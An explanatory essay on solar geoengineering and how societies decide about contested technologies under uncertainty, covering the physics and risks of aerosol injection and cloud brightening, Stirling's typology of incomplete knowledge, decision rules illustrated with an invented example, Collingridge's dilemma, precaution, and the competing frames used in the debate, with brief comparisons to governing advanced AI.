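# How contested technologies are framed and governed under uncertainty, from solar geoengineering to advanced AI

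## What solar geoengineering is and why it is contested

Solar geoengineering is a group of proposed methods for cooling the Earth by reflecting more sunlight back to space. Many scientists call it solar radiation modification or solar radiation management, usually shortened to SRM. Clouds, airborne particles, gases and the ground already reflect about 30% of incoming sunlight, and the proposals would raise that share slightly. Most research concerns two of them: stratospheric aerosol injection, which would put reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and marine cloud brightening, which would spray sea salt into low clouds over the ocean. Most of what scientists know about these two methods comes from computer models.

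### How the two methods would cool the planet

Volcanoes supply the best physical evidence that particles high in the atmosphere cool the surface. In June 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw an estimated 10 to 18 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins about 8 km up near the poles and 20 km up in the tropics. There the gas formed sulfuric acid, which condensed into fine droplets that scattered sunlight. By mid-1992, the average global surface temperature had fallen by 0.3 to 0.5 °C, according to *Solar radiation modification* (2025), an assessment by the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of science. The cooling faded over a few years as the droplets fell out of the air.

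Stratospheric aerosol injection would do the same thing deliberately and continuously. High-flying aircraft would release sulfur dioxide, or another reflective material such as calcium carbonate, and winds would spread it across a hemisphere within months. The particles would last about a year, so the flights would have to continue for as long as anyone wanted the cooling. In modelling studies, 1 °C of cooling requires 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, very roughly the amount released by Pinatubo. A single eruption cools the planet by less than 1 °C because its particles disappear before the oceans have had time to respond. Delivering that much sulfur dioxide would take around 1,800 flights a day, each carrying 15 tonnes, compared with about 650 daily take-offs at London Heathrow.

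Pinatubo is only a partial guide to the effects of solar geoengineering. A single pulse of particles cools the land much faster than the sea, and we can learn little from it about how ocean and wind patterns would respond to decades of injection. Continuous injection would also produce larger particles, which reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall out sooner. Each additional tonne would therefore cool the planet less than the one before.

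Marine cloud brightening would make low ocean clouds reflect more sunlight. Ships would spray fine sea salt into clean air beneath the clouds. Because cloud droplets form around tiny particles, the salt would divide the water among more and smaller droplets, making the clouds brighter. Sulfur in ordinary ship exhaust already does this by accident, leaving bright streaks known as ship tracks. In 2020 the International Maritime Organization cut the permitted sulfur content of fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%, and ship tracks became about a quarter less common. Most modelling studies estimate that the lost reflection added up to 0.03–0.08 °C of warming over about a decade.

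The engineering is much less advanced than for aircraft. Rain and settling remove salt particles within days or less, and the Royal Society calculates that 1 °C of cooling might need about 27,000 sprayers running continuously at perfect efficiency. Current sprayers cannot make enough particles of the right size, and at that scale they would need far more energy than is practical. In some conditions the extra particles could darken clouds. One field trial has shown that salt sprayed at the sea surface raises particle numbers at the base of the clouds, but nobody has yet shown that this brightens the clouds.

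### How this differs from cutting emissions and removing carbon

Cutting emissions limits the build-up of greenhouse gases, and carbon dioxide removal takes out gas already in the air. Solar geoengineering masks part of the warming but leaves the gas in the air, so the sea would keep absorbing carbon dioxide and becoming more acidic.

The three also work at different speeds. According to SRM360, a website that covers the field, ending carbon dioxide emissions would stop further warming without reversing it, carbon removal could then slowly lower temperatures, and reflecting sunlight could offset warming while the other two took effect. Solar geoengineering is the only known method that could begin to lower temperatures within a few years. Researchers call its temporary use alongside deep emissions cuts "peak-shaving". Temporary use may still last decades or centuries, and nobody would know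 at the start how long, because that depends on how quickly emissions fall, how much carbon removal becomes available and how sensitive the climate turns out to be. If emissions stayed high, the amount of sunlight reflected would have to keep growing.

### What is known and what is not

The most secure finding is that solar geoengineering would cool the planet. The Royal Society judges the evidence robust that a deployment coordinated across both hemispheres would reduce the average temperature, along with sea-level rise, wildfires and extreme rainfall. The size of the response is less certain. When researchers gave five climate models the same annual injection of 20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide, the Earth's energy balance fell by between 0.8 and 2 watts per square metre, whereas the carbon dioxide added since pre-industrial times has raised it by about 2.3. Results for cloud brightening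 vary far more. In three models of nominally identical deployments, the effect of each tonne of salt differed more than fifteenfold.

Solar geoengineering could not restore both global temperature and global rainfall to an earlier state. Dimming sunlight reduces evaporation and makes the air more stable, so it lowers average rainfall more per degree of cooling than cutting greenhouse gases would. Rainfall also depends heavily on where the particles go. Cooling one hemisphere pushes the tropical rain belt towards the other, and northern volcanic eruptions have been a leading cause of drought in the Sahel. Models suggest that roughly equal injections north and south of the equator would avoid most of this shift. But the models still differ on which regions would become wetter or drier, and many simulate the Asian summer monsoon poorly even without geoengineering. Cloud brightening also affects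 distant rainfall in several models, where treating clouds over the south-east Atlantic dries the Amazon.

Watching the real climate would not settle these questions quickly. Keys and colleagues repeatedly simulated Beijing's temperature with injections beginning in 2035, changing only the natural variability of the weather between runs. Over the first decade, the results ranged from apparent recovery to continued warming. Depending on the run, people living through that decade could reasonably have concluded that the programme was working or that it had failed.

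Damage to the ozone layer is a smaller but real concern. Sulfate particles provide surfaces on which chlorine and similar pollutants destroy ozone, and they also heat the stratosphere, which changes its chemistry and winds. Modelling to date indicates that sulfate particles could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. The ozone loss from surface reactions should weaken as these pollutants, which come from chemicals that are now banned, clear from the air.

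Published estimates put the cost of stratospheric aerosol injection at a few tens of billions of US dollars a year for each degree of cooling. Estimates for cloud brightening rest on too little evidence to be reliable. Neither set of estimates includes any damage the methods might cause. The Royal Society concludes that cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, and that governance, ethics and deployment design matter more.

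A low price also makes it easier to start a large-scale solar geoengineering programme, which would be dangerous to stop suddenly. The rapid warming that would follow is called termination shock. The particles would be gone within a year or two, while the greenhouse gases remained. At least half of the masked warming would return within a decade, and the climate would be close to its untreated state within one or two decades. If the programme had been masking 0.4 °C or more, temperatures would rise faster than in any recent decade, too fast for many ecosystems to adapt. However, an interruption of a few months to a year should do little harm if injections resume. A gradual phase-out would avoid the shock, but it requires governments to keep cooperating for as long as the programme lasts.

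It is unclear which governments those would be. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board notes that no comprehensive international framework covers either research or deployment. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, conclude that only the United States and China could carry out large-scale injection over other countries' objections. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) likewise reports a finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. Having fewer possible deployers does not make the outcome much fairer, since a country whose monsoon is at stake may still have no say. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, sees states and companies increasingly pursuing the technology for strategic advantage.

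### Why interest has grown

The idea goes back to the 1960s. Interest grew after 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen called for research, but most climate scientists still avoided the subject for years. "Geoengineering has been pretty taboo for a long time," the climate scientist Jessica Wan told O'Callaghan (2026), in *'It's extremely controversial'*, partly because people saw it as a way to put off cutting emissions.

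Governments agreed in Paris to pursue efforts to hold warming to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. Warming reached about 1.6 °C in 2024, although the ten-year average was still about 1.24 °C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has acknowledged that a sustained breach of the 1.5 °C limit is highly probable even if governments take further action. In 2024 it estimated that warming under existing policies would peak at about 3.1 °C this century. Now that a UN body treats overshoot as likely, it is hard to avoid the question of what to do during it.

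The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since committed £57 million to the field, including some for small outdoor experiments, and the Natural Environment Research Council has committed another £10 million. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, reports that a private company, Stardust Solutions, has raised $60 million to develop a proprietary particle that it intends to sell to governments. In November 2026, Heatmap News reported on a private gathering of researchers, advocates and funders (*Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026).

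### Disputed verdicts and the terms of the debate

Experts have drawn different conclusions from much the same science. The Royal Society wrote that solar geoengineering could at best supplement emissions cuts, but that policymakers might one day judge its risks smaller than those of going without it. UNEP's working paper *Solar Radiation Modification* (May 2026) stated that current knowledge "does not support SRM as a viable climate response". Four months later, a leading scientist told a panel in New York that solar geoengineering deserved to be treated as a serious option (*Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel*, 2026).

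Part of this gap is about wording. In SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts*, the Ghanaian climate scientist Kwesi Quagraine thinks UNEP conflated the claim that the evidence is too weak to justify deployment with the claim that the evidence counts against the technology ever being viable. He accepts the first but finds no support for the second in the major assessments. Janos Pasztor, who formerly led a body promoting international governance of the technology, adds that viability is a political judgement as well as a scientific one. Both objections seem right. UNEP's own summary describes deep uncertainty about whether the methods would work safely, which is a reason not to deploy them now but leaves the longer-term question open. Campaigners for a non-use agreement, a proposed international commitment not to fund, patent, test outdoors or deploy the technology,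 instead see uncertainty as a reason to rule it out, as the title of the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use* indicates.

A **frame** is a way of describing an issue that makes some considerations prominent and leaves others out. Even the technology's name frames it. The Royal Society replaced "management" with "modification" in "solar radiation management" because "management" might suggest a degree of control that nobody has. Another common frame compares the risks of deployment with those of unchecked warming. Silvia Ribeiro, a long-time conservation advocate quoted in Inside Climate News' *UN Sessions on Solar Geoengineering Trigger Unease*, objects that this comparison is too narrow.

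**Moral hazard**, which some writers call mitigation deterrence, here means the worry that the prospect of solar geoengineering weakens efforts to cut emissions. If the worry is justified, termination shock would also be worse, because every tonne of carbon dioxide that countries fail to cut adds to the warming that the particles mask.

**Governance** covers all the rules, norms, funding conditions and procedures that steer an activity, whether binding or voluntary, public or private. Examples include treaties and funders' oversight committees. What governance should permit depends on the activity. Research includes modelling, laboratory work and outdoor experiments, which are usually too small to affect the climate. Talati gives the example of releasing about a kilogram of particles, far less than an aircraft emits in one flight. Deployment means releasing enough material to change the climate.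 Opponents often treat outdoor experiments as a step towards deployment. Public and political opposition helped to end two prominent experiments in 2024, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) describes bills in many US states to ban or strictly regulate both outdoor research and deployment.

The physics makes it hard to separate testing from deployment. Small experiments can show how particles form, spread and react, but not how a monsoon would respond. By one estimate, a three-month test in the tropics would need three times Pinatubo's effect on the Earth's energy balance before satellites could detect it with confidence, and an intervention that large would hardly count as a test. Researchers would therefore have to rely on models to answer some of the most important questions before deployment.

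**Advanced AI**, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors, raises the same kind of problem. It could bring large benefits, but experts disagree about how serious its dangers are, and governments and companies must make decisions about it before anyone can settle the disagreement. According to Talati, AI has already spread widely without a shared global framework to govern it, while there is still a narrow window to set rules for solar geoengineering first.

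## Theories of deciding when outcomes cannot be predicted

In decision theory, the study of how to choose between options with uncertain results, the standard method is to choose the option with the highest expected value. This is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Regulators' risk assessments follow much the same logic. The method works only if people can list the outcomes, agree on how good or bad they are and estimate how likely they are. With solar geoengineering, all three steps are in doubt. Some theorists have responded by working out which kinds of knowledge are missing. Others have asked how a society can keep control of a technology whose effects it cannot foresee.

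### Four states of knowledge

Andy Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, sorts incomplete knowledge by how confident people are about the probabilities and about the outcomes themselves. *Keep it complex* (2010) presented the four resulting states to scientists and matched different methods to each.

| State | Probabilities | Outcomes | Suitable methods | Example from solar geoengineering |
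|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Known well enough to calculate | Known and agreed | Risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis | Accident rates on delivery flights, after some years of flying |
| Uncertainty | No firm basis | Known and agreed | Scenarios, sensitivity tests, ranges, several decision rules side by side | Whether a particular region would become wetter or drier |
| Ambiguity | May be known | Disputed | Multicriteria mapping, Q-method, scenario workshops, public deliberation | Whether control by a few powerful states counts as a harm |
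| Ignorance | Unknown | Some not yet imagined | Reversible steps, flexibility, several approaches at once | An effect on the stratosphere that no model includes |

The standard method works under risk, and Stirling accepts it for airline safety and familiar diseases, where long records are a fair guide to the future.

Uncertainty here has the narrower meaning that the economist Frank Knight distinguished from risk in 1921. People can say what might happen but have no sound basis for a single set of probabilities. Disagreement between climate models about regional rainfall is an example. A researcher can count how many models show a region drying, but the count is not a probability, because the models share assumptions and may all leave out the same process. For such cases, Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, recommends methods that keep the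 range of answers visible. Interval analysis carries a range through a calculation instead of a single figure, and sensitivity testing shows how much the answer changes when an assumption changes.

Ambiguity is disagreement about which outcomes matter and how to describe them. It can continue even after the outcomes have occurred. Much of the argument over genetically modified (GM) crops, for example, was about whether "harm" meant damage to health, to small farmers' livelihoods or to control over seeds. Solar geoengineering is at least as open to such disagreement. The climate scientist Alan Robock listed 20 reasons why it might be a bad idea, ranging from changes in local weather to military use and moral hazard (Stilgoe, 2015, *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*). These concerns cannot all be measured in a common unit. In multicriteria mapping, each participant therefore chooses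 criteria, scores the options against them and gives each criterion a weight. This produces a separate ranking for each participant and shows why the rankings differ. Researchers have since used a related method, deliberative mapping, to compare responses to climate change.

Ignorance means not knowing what the possible outcomes are. When manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), nobody had thought that they might destroy ozone, so no risk assessment could have assigned that outcome a probability. Nobody can name an equivalent for solar geoengineering, because any outcome they could name would already be a known possibility. Researchers can only identify where surprises are likely. One obvious place to look is decades of continuous aerosol injection, which has no volcanic precedent.

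The four states usually occur together. *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016) describes them as aspects of a problem to check for, all of which can be present in a single proposal.

### How expert advice closes down choices

Stirling mainly criticizes advisers for treating all four states as risk. Politicians want a definitive answer, so committees spend hours negotiating a single probability or an agreed statement, which hides disagreements and gaps in knowledge. This "closes down" the choice, because options that look reasonable under other assumptions are dropped before the people accountable for the decision have seen them.

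His most striking evidence is a comparison of 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many of the studies reported very small error ranges or none, but results across all 63 differed by many orders of magnitude. The results for different technologies overlapped so much that a minister could have found support for almost any ranking of them.

Stirling's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* describes nuclear safety models that estimated a given reactor would have a large radioactive release less than once in a million years. In practice, the one meltdown at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima amount to more than one for every 4,000 years of reactor operation. Even if we count the Fukushima meltdowns as one accident because they had a common cause, the models underestimated the frequency more than a hundredfold.

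In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental lawyer Edward Parson judges the same history a success, counting deaths instead of releases. He cites a projection of about 4,000 early cancer deaths from Chernobyl and almost none among the public from radiation at Fukushima, compared with 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone. Stirling and Parson agree on what happened but differ over what to measure, so a better model of reactor failure would not settle their disagreement.

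Stirling proposes that advisers present several reasonable interpretations, each with its assumptions. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee does something similar when it publishes its members' differing recommendations on interest rates, along with their reasons, and it still sets a rate. When Stirling and a colleague mapped experts' views on GM crops in 1999, civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use", but the cabinet minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them. These examples suggest that such advice is workable, but they are too few, and rely too much on his own recollection, to establish that it leads to better decisions.

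Many statisticians reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, so a person can always state one, however thin the evidence, and doing so is the only consistent way to compare options. Stirling, Hayes and Delborne (2018), in *Towards inclusive social appraisal*, reply that sometimes neither past records nor models justify confidence in any particular set of probabilities. Stirling also quotes the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's statement that probabilities "do not exist". The quotation fits Stirling's argument poorly, because de Finetti helped to found the Bayesian view and meant that probabilities exist only in people's minds.

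The disagreement is narrow, because Stirling accepts that people can assign personal probabilities under uncertainty and denies only that calculation can combine them into one objective figure. If one expert puts the chance of serious harm at 20% and another at 80%, an official estimate of 50% matches neither view, and a minister who sees only that estimate won't know that the experts disagree.

### A worked example

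Suppose a government must either proceed with a new technology or hold back, and nobody knows whether the technology will turn out to be benign or harmful. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| | Technology is benign | Technology is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | −3 | −3 |
| Proceed | +5 | −8 |

Holding back scores −3 in both columns because the original problem continues whatever the technology would have done.

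A government that follows the maximin rule picks the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst result is −3 for holding back and −8 for proceeding, so the government holds back.

A government that follows minimax regret chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the gap between the score it gets and the best score available in that column. If the technology is benign, holding back scores −3 instead of 5, a regret of 8. If the technology is harmful, proceeding scores −8 instead of −3, a regret of 5. The government therefore proceeds, because the maximum regret is 5 for proceeding and 8 for holding back.

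To use expected value, the government needs a probability of harm, *p*. Holding back is worth −3. Proceeding is worth 5(1 − *p*) − 8*p*, or 5 − 13*p*, which is more than −3 only if *p* is below 8/13, or about 62%. The two experts above would therefore give opposite advice. At the compromise figure of 50%, proceeding has the higher expected value, but the calculation doesn't show that one of them strongly disagreed.

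Maximin and minimax regret are both meant for cautious people who lack probabilities, yet they lead to opposite choices here. Which rule is right depends on whether the government is more afraid of a disaster or of a missed opportunity, not on any further fact about the technology's design. Stirling suggests that advisers show what follows from each rule and leave the choice between them to the people accountable for it.

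Ambiguity is a more serious problem because it affects the scores themselves. A country whose farmers depend on the monsoon might score the harmful outcome at −12. The maximum regret from proceeding then rises to 9, so minimax regret now favours holding back, and under expected value the government should proceed only if *p* is below 8/17, or about 47%. A low-lying island state might score holding back at −9, because continued warming threatens its territory. Proceeding is then better in both columns, so all three rules favour it.

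Someone else might object that the table leaves out an option, such as spending the money on adapting to heat and drought. If adaptation scored −1 in either case, its maximum regret would be 6, compared with 7 for proceeding and 8 for holding back. A government using either maximin or minimax regret would then choose adaptation. Whoever lists the options can therefore determine the answer.

Averaging the scores does not remove the problem, because somebody must decide how much each country counts. Voting has its own difficulties. Imagine three countries with these preferences, from best to worst:

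- deployment, research, ban
- research, ban, deployment
- ban, deployment, research

Two of the three prefer deployment to research, two prefer research to a ban, and two prefer a ban to deployment, so majority voting produces no winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Stirling concludes that under ambiguity a definitive science-based decision is "a fundamental contradiction in terms". His claim is stronger than the theorem, which rules out only a method guaranteed to work for every possible set of preferences. When people's preferences are similar, there may still be a clear answer.

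Ignorance would add a column that nobody knows how to label. None of the three rules can take account of it.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The worked example treats the decision as a single event, but governments can often start something, watch what happens and change course. This becomes harder as a technology spreads. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). At first a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around it, and control is slow and expensive.

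Collingridge also proposed a way to make decisions despite the dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), argue that later writers often cite the dilemma but too rarely mention his remedies. He assumed that people would make mistakes, so he wanted decisions to be "corrigible", or easy to correct, with errors found quickly, low costs for fixing them and alternatives available. He distrusted projects with large units, long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. He also wanted people outside a project to keep scrutinising it, because its own experts tend to be too optimistic.

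His warning about what he called the hedging circle bears closely on moral hazard. Planners expand the electricity supply in case demand grows. Consumers get used to plentiful power, demand does grow, and the planners appear to have been right. Similarly, a government that prepared solar geoengineering in case emissions stayed high might help keep them high.

Stratospheric aerosol injection only partly meets Collingridge's standards. A small programme would be easy to end, but a large one would risk termination shock, and natural variability could hide its mistakes for a decade. The longer it masked the warming from rising emissions, the harder it would be to correct.

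The dilemma is a tendency that does not hold for every technology. Parson reviewed about 40 years of experience and found that regulators had generally coped well where a new technology caused harm in familiar ways, as with many air pollutants. They had also done well where engineers could build in layers of protection, as in aviation, and where the danger came from research that funders could pause, as in the early experiments with recombinant DNA. They struggled when the mechanism of harm was new, when the harm depended on how people and governments reacted, and when one name covered a loose collection of techniques. Parson uses climate engineering as an example of the second and third difficulties, and artificial intelligence as an example of the third.

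This suggests that solar geoengineering research should be easier to govern than deployment, at least while public funders pay for most of it. Funders have less control when companies use their own money. For the hard cases, Parson proposes acting before regulators know exactly which controls they need, and giving them the power to tighten or loosen the rules as they learn. He acknowledges that this has the drawback of shifting authority from elected bodies to technical ones.

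Corrigibility is a good reason to prefer small, reversible steps, but it is a less useful guide when waiting is also hard to reverse. A government that postpones solar geoengineering can reconsider later, but any species that warming wipes out in the meantime will still be extinct.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a guide to acting before the evidence is complete. Its most widely accepted version, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full ..." is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This version, usually considered a weak form of the principle, does not specify what to do.

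Strong forms of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof to whoever proposes an activity, who must show that it is safe enough. *The Idea of Precaution* examines a demanding ethical version, in which people have a duty to prevent or limit possible damage even if they know only that its probability is above zero. Treaties and national laws word the principle in many other ways, with different legal effects.

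Critics of the strong form of the precautionary principle object that inaction also carries risk. If researchers had to prove a drug safe before giving it to anyone, they could never run the trials that might prove it. The principle seems to forbid deploying solar geoengineering, because nobody can rule out severe drought. But continued warming may also cause severe drought, so the same reasoning forbids leaving the climate alone, and the principle offers no way to choose between the two.

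Stirling replies that precaution applies equally to all the options, including doing nothing, so demanding proof of safety only from the new technology misapplies it. He sees precaution mainly as a way of investigating. Regulators should compare more alternatives, examine claimed benefits as closely as alleged risks, and look for gaps in what they know. The result may be a licence, a monitoring requirement or a compensation scheme instead of a ban. Slowing one technology also usually helps another, as restrictions on nuclear power have helped renewables.

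Applying precaution evenly answers the charge of bias. A government that does so will understand its options better but may still face two dangerous ones. Stirling (2014), in *Towards Innovation Democracy*, suggests that when several paths seem to have similar advantages and drawbacks, the one that is easier to reverse should be preferred. For solar geoengineering, this rule meets the same difficulty as corrigibility, since both large-scale deployment and prolonged warming can be hard to undo. Luján and Todt, in *Precaution*, accept that the precautionary principle changes how people argue about technological risks, but add that it does not prevent the conflicts and leaves decision-makers a good deal of discretion.

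Campaigners who equate precaution with non-use therefore need to do more than invoke the precautionary principle. They also need to show that using solar geoengineering is more dangerous than going without it, or that there are better ways to reduce the dangers of going without it.

### Responsible innovation

European and UK funders adopted responsible innovation as an approach to research policy in the 2010s. It shifts attention from the finished product to the conduct of the people developing it. Genus and Stirling describe four parts. Anticipation means exploring what might follow from the work, including unintended effects, without claiming to predict it. Reflection means examining the purposes and assumptions behind the work. Inclusion means hearing from the public and others with an interest, early enough for their views to matter. Responsiveness means changing the direction or pace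 of the work as a result.

Responsiveness is the hardest of the four to achieve because it may require researchers to abandon work they have planned. A UK research council applied the approach to SPICE, a proposed balloon experiment, by requiring the team to pass a stage-gate review before launch.

The approach gives researchers and funders useful questions to ask at each stage. But Genus and Stirling find that its supporters have paid too little attention to power. If a funder carries on despite public objections, it is unclear who can make it stop. Genus and Stirling also warn that institutions may use the approach to make it easier to introduce a technology they have already chosen, without reconsidering that choice. Its supporters also have no settled way to decide who counts as affected, which is a serious gap for a technology that would alter temperatures worldwide.

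*Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* raises an objection from the opposite side, that failing to innovate is irresponsible too. A funder could follow all four parts of the approach and still not know how much delay is too much.

### Geoengineering as a collective experiment

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, questions the line between researching solar geoengineering and using it. Scientists often discuss geoengineering as if it were a finished object whose effects they only need to assess. Stilgoe suggests treating the word as a verb that describes something researchers, funders and governments are doing together and could do differently.

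He also argues that the first deployment would be an experiment on everyone on the planet, with no second Earth to leave untreated for comparison. This would be true even if, as some researchers think, carefully varying the size of a trial would make it easier to test the technology without deploying it.

Every experiment takes some things for granted to investigate others, and Stilgoe regards the choice of what to take for granted as political. Most researchers had assumed that putting particles into the stratosphere would be cheap and easy, and studied what would happen next. The SPICE team instead treated cost and feasibility as open questions. David Keith, a prominent geoengineering researcher, considered this misguided because he thought the important problems were environmental risk and who would be in control.

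Keith and Parson proposed limiting geoengineering experiments by their physical effects, banning those above a certain size and allowing those below a much lower one. Stilgoe objects that physical size is a poor guide to what worries people. SPICE would have sprayed a few dozen litres of water, which all sides agreed was harmless, but they disputed where the research might lead. He therefore wants experimenters to open their intentions to scrutiny and let outsiders help define the experiment. He even asks whether computer modelling should be free from public oversight, given how strongly its results have shaped expectations of the technology.

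Stilgoe does not conclude that every experiment needs more regulation from above, and he recognises that the idea of a collective experiment could become too broad to mean anything. That danger is real, because researchers cannot obtain everyone's consent if the whole world is taking part, and Stilgoe gives no procedure for deciding whose refusal should stop a project. A limit based on an experiment's physical size misses much of what people care about, but a researcher can at least tell whether an experiment falls below it.

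## How supporters and opponents describe solar geoengineering, and the arguments they make

People who disagree about which outcomes matter usually also describe a technology differently. Six frames recur in the debate over solar geoengineering. Supporters tend to present it as a response to a climate emergency, as insurance, or as a way to buy time. Opponents more often call it a technical fix or an injustice to the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Security analysts treat it as something states compete over.

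| Frame | Who uses it | What it makes prominent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate emergency | Scientists and funders who want more research | The danger of warming and the shortage of time | Who declares the emergency, and other ways to respond |
| Insurance or plan B | Scientists, especially around the Royal Society's 2009 report | Preparing for something without wanting it | Harm to other people, and decades of upkeep |
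| Buying time | Supporters of temporary use alongside emissions cuts | A limited role with an end date | Whether governments would use the time |
| Technical fix | Early enthusiasts, now mostly opponents | For enthusiasts, control over the climate; for opponents, neglect of fossil fuels | For enthusiasts, regional differences; for opponents, plans to use it only as a supplement |
| Injustice to the Global South | Campaigners and some scholars | Who decides and who bears the harm | What unchecked warming would do to the same people |
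| Strategic rivalry | Security analysts | The interests of powerful states and companies | Countries too weak to compete |

Several of these frames first spread through metaphors. Nerlich and Jaspal (2012), in *Metaphors we die by?*, analysed 91 trade-press articles from 1988 to 2010, many from the popular magazine New Scientist. The earliest articles were dry and technical. The first run of metaphors appeared in September 2000, when a New Scientist writer described "a dimmer switch on the sun" and "a global thermostat". Most later metaphors came from scientists quoted by journalists, especially a small group that one science writer nicknamed the "geoclique". Nerlich and Jaspal chose the trade press because they expected favourable language there, so their results reflect how early advocates talked rather than how newspapers in general covered the subject.

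### Emergency, insurance and buying time

The emergency frame depends on an argument that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, one of its critics, calls "arm the future". In shortened form it runs:

1. Cutting emissions is by far the best way to deal with climate change.
2. Governments have made little progress on this and show little sign of making more.
3. If that continues, people may eventually have to choose between catastrophic climate impacts and geoengineering.
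4. Both options are bad, but geoengineering is less bad.
5. Nobody will be able to choose geoengineering at that point unless serious research starts soon.
6. Research should therefore start now.

Step 4 assumes the answer to a question that research is meant to settle. The argument doesn't need this assumption, because research would be worth doing even if geoengineering only *might* prove less bad. Step 3 is harder to fix. It allows only two options, but a government facing disaster could also cut emissions faster, protect people from heat and floods, or help them move. Leaving out an option can change the decision, as the adaptation example showed.

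Nerlich and Jaspal conclude that talk of catastrophe was closing down debate, in Stirling's sense, by presenting geoengineering as the only alternative to disaster. They also quote a warning from the psychologist Adam Corner and colleagues that presenting the technology as an answer to an emergency may artificially raise public approval of research, though only experiments can show whether it does.

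Supporters often soften the emergency frame by comparing geoengineering to safety equipment or medical treatment. The climate scientist Ken Caldeira hoped never to need a parachute but wanted one handy if his plane was going down. Stephen Schneider, another climate scientist, compared research to practising emergency surgery, and David Keith compared it to learning the risks of chemotherapy before anyone has cancer. John Shepherd, who chaired the Royal Society's 2009 study, preferred the term "plan B".

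These comparisons make the fair point that people can study something they hope never to use. They describe solar geoengineering itself less well. An insurance policy pays out after a loss and does not cause losses to the neighbours. A parachute has been tested many times and is needed for a few minutes, whereas aerosol injection might have to continue for decades. A country could not refuse a change in the amount of sunlight reaching it the way a cancer patient can refuse chemotherapy. Gardiner also asks why geoengineering should be *the* plan B when other backups are possible, and fears that it will distract from plan A.

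Supporters who say solar geoengineering would buy time make a more modest claim, presenting it as temporary "peak-shaving". The weakness is that nothing obliges governments to use the time. Critics in the trade press called it a Band-Aid. In 2010, Bob Inglis, a Republican member of the US Congress, compared it to padding cars against drunk drivers instead of stopping drunk driving.

Supporters have also used addiction as a metaphor. Schneider argued that if a heroin addict absolutely refuses treatment, methadone is better than heroin. Caldeira used the metaphor to warn that people who became addicted to a planetary sunshade could suffer a painful withdrawal if someone suddenly cut off the supply, which is a fair description of termination shock.

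### How the technical fix became an accusation

The most common image in Nerlich and Jaspal's collection was the sunshade, which appeared 29 times. "Thermostat" appeared seven times, often with verbs such as "tweak" or "turn down". Writers also described geoengineering as part of a "toolbox" and, from late 2009, wrote about "hacking the planet", calling small field tests "micro-hacks". These images all present the climate as a machine that a competent engineer can adjust. David Santillo of Greenpeace objected that there is no single global thermostat, and the trade-off between temperature and rainfall supports his objection.

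Today people use the phrase mainly as a criticism. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign opposes what it calls "planetary techno-fixes". Its website lists a press article that compares the UK's research programme to treating cancer with aspirin, which leaves the tumour untreated. Both sides use medical comparisons, since Keith compares solar geoengineering to chemotherapy, which is unpleasant but may save the patient.

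Opponents are right that reflecting sunlight does nothing about the greenhouse gases in the air, but their accusation is a less fair description of what most supporters propose. Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, find that virtually every expert assessment since 2009 has repeated that solar geoengineering should not replace emissions cuts. That consensus is not binding, so a government that wanted a quick fix could adopt the technology without cutting emissions.

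### Justice and rivalry

Supporters and opponents both appeal to justice. In *Geoengineering and Public Policy*, Möller describes supporters who argue that the people most vulnerable to climate change would gain most from stratospheric aerosol injection. Critics find this argument neo-colonial because they think the technique would reinforce the economic and political power of those who already have it. Both claims could be true, since a poor country might suffer less heat and still have no say over how much sunlight others reflect.

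Möller adds that very few of the people whose interests are at stake take part in the conversation. The philosopher Kyle Powys Whyte argues that the debate leaves Indigenous peoples little room to express their concerns, because many of them would treat geoengineering as part of a wider discussion of colonialism, while researchers usually ask about it separately.

The rivalry frame focuses on who wants solar geoengineering and why. Official assessments usually evaluate whether a method works and what its side effects are. The six articles that Lazard edited in November 2026 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, instead examine how several states and global industries see their own interests. The contributors infer these positions from public information and do not present them as definitive.

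McLaren points out in *It's Not the Climate, Stupid* that most studies assume whoever deployed solar geoengineering would pursue climate goals, and almost all assume a benign global planner. A government seeking an advantage over its rivals might choose a different amount of cooling or a different injection site from the carefully balanced programmes that researchers model, and the models would then be a poor guide to what happened.

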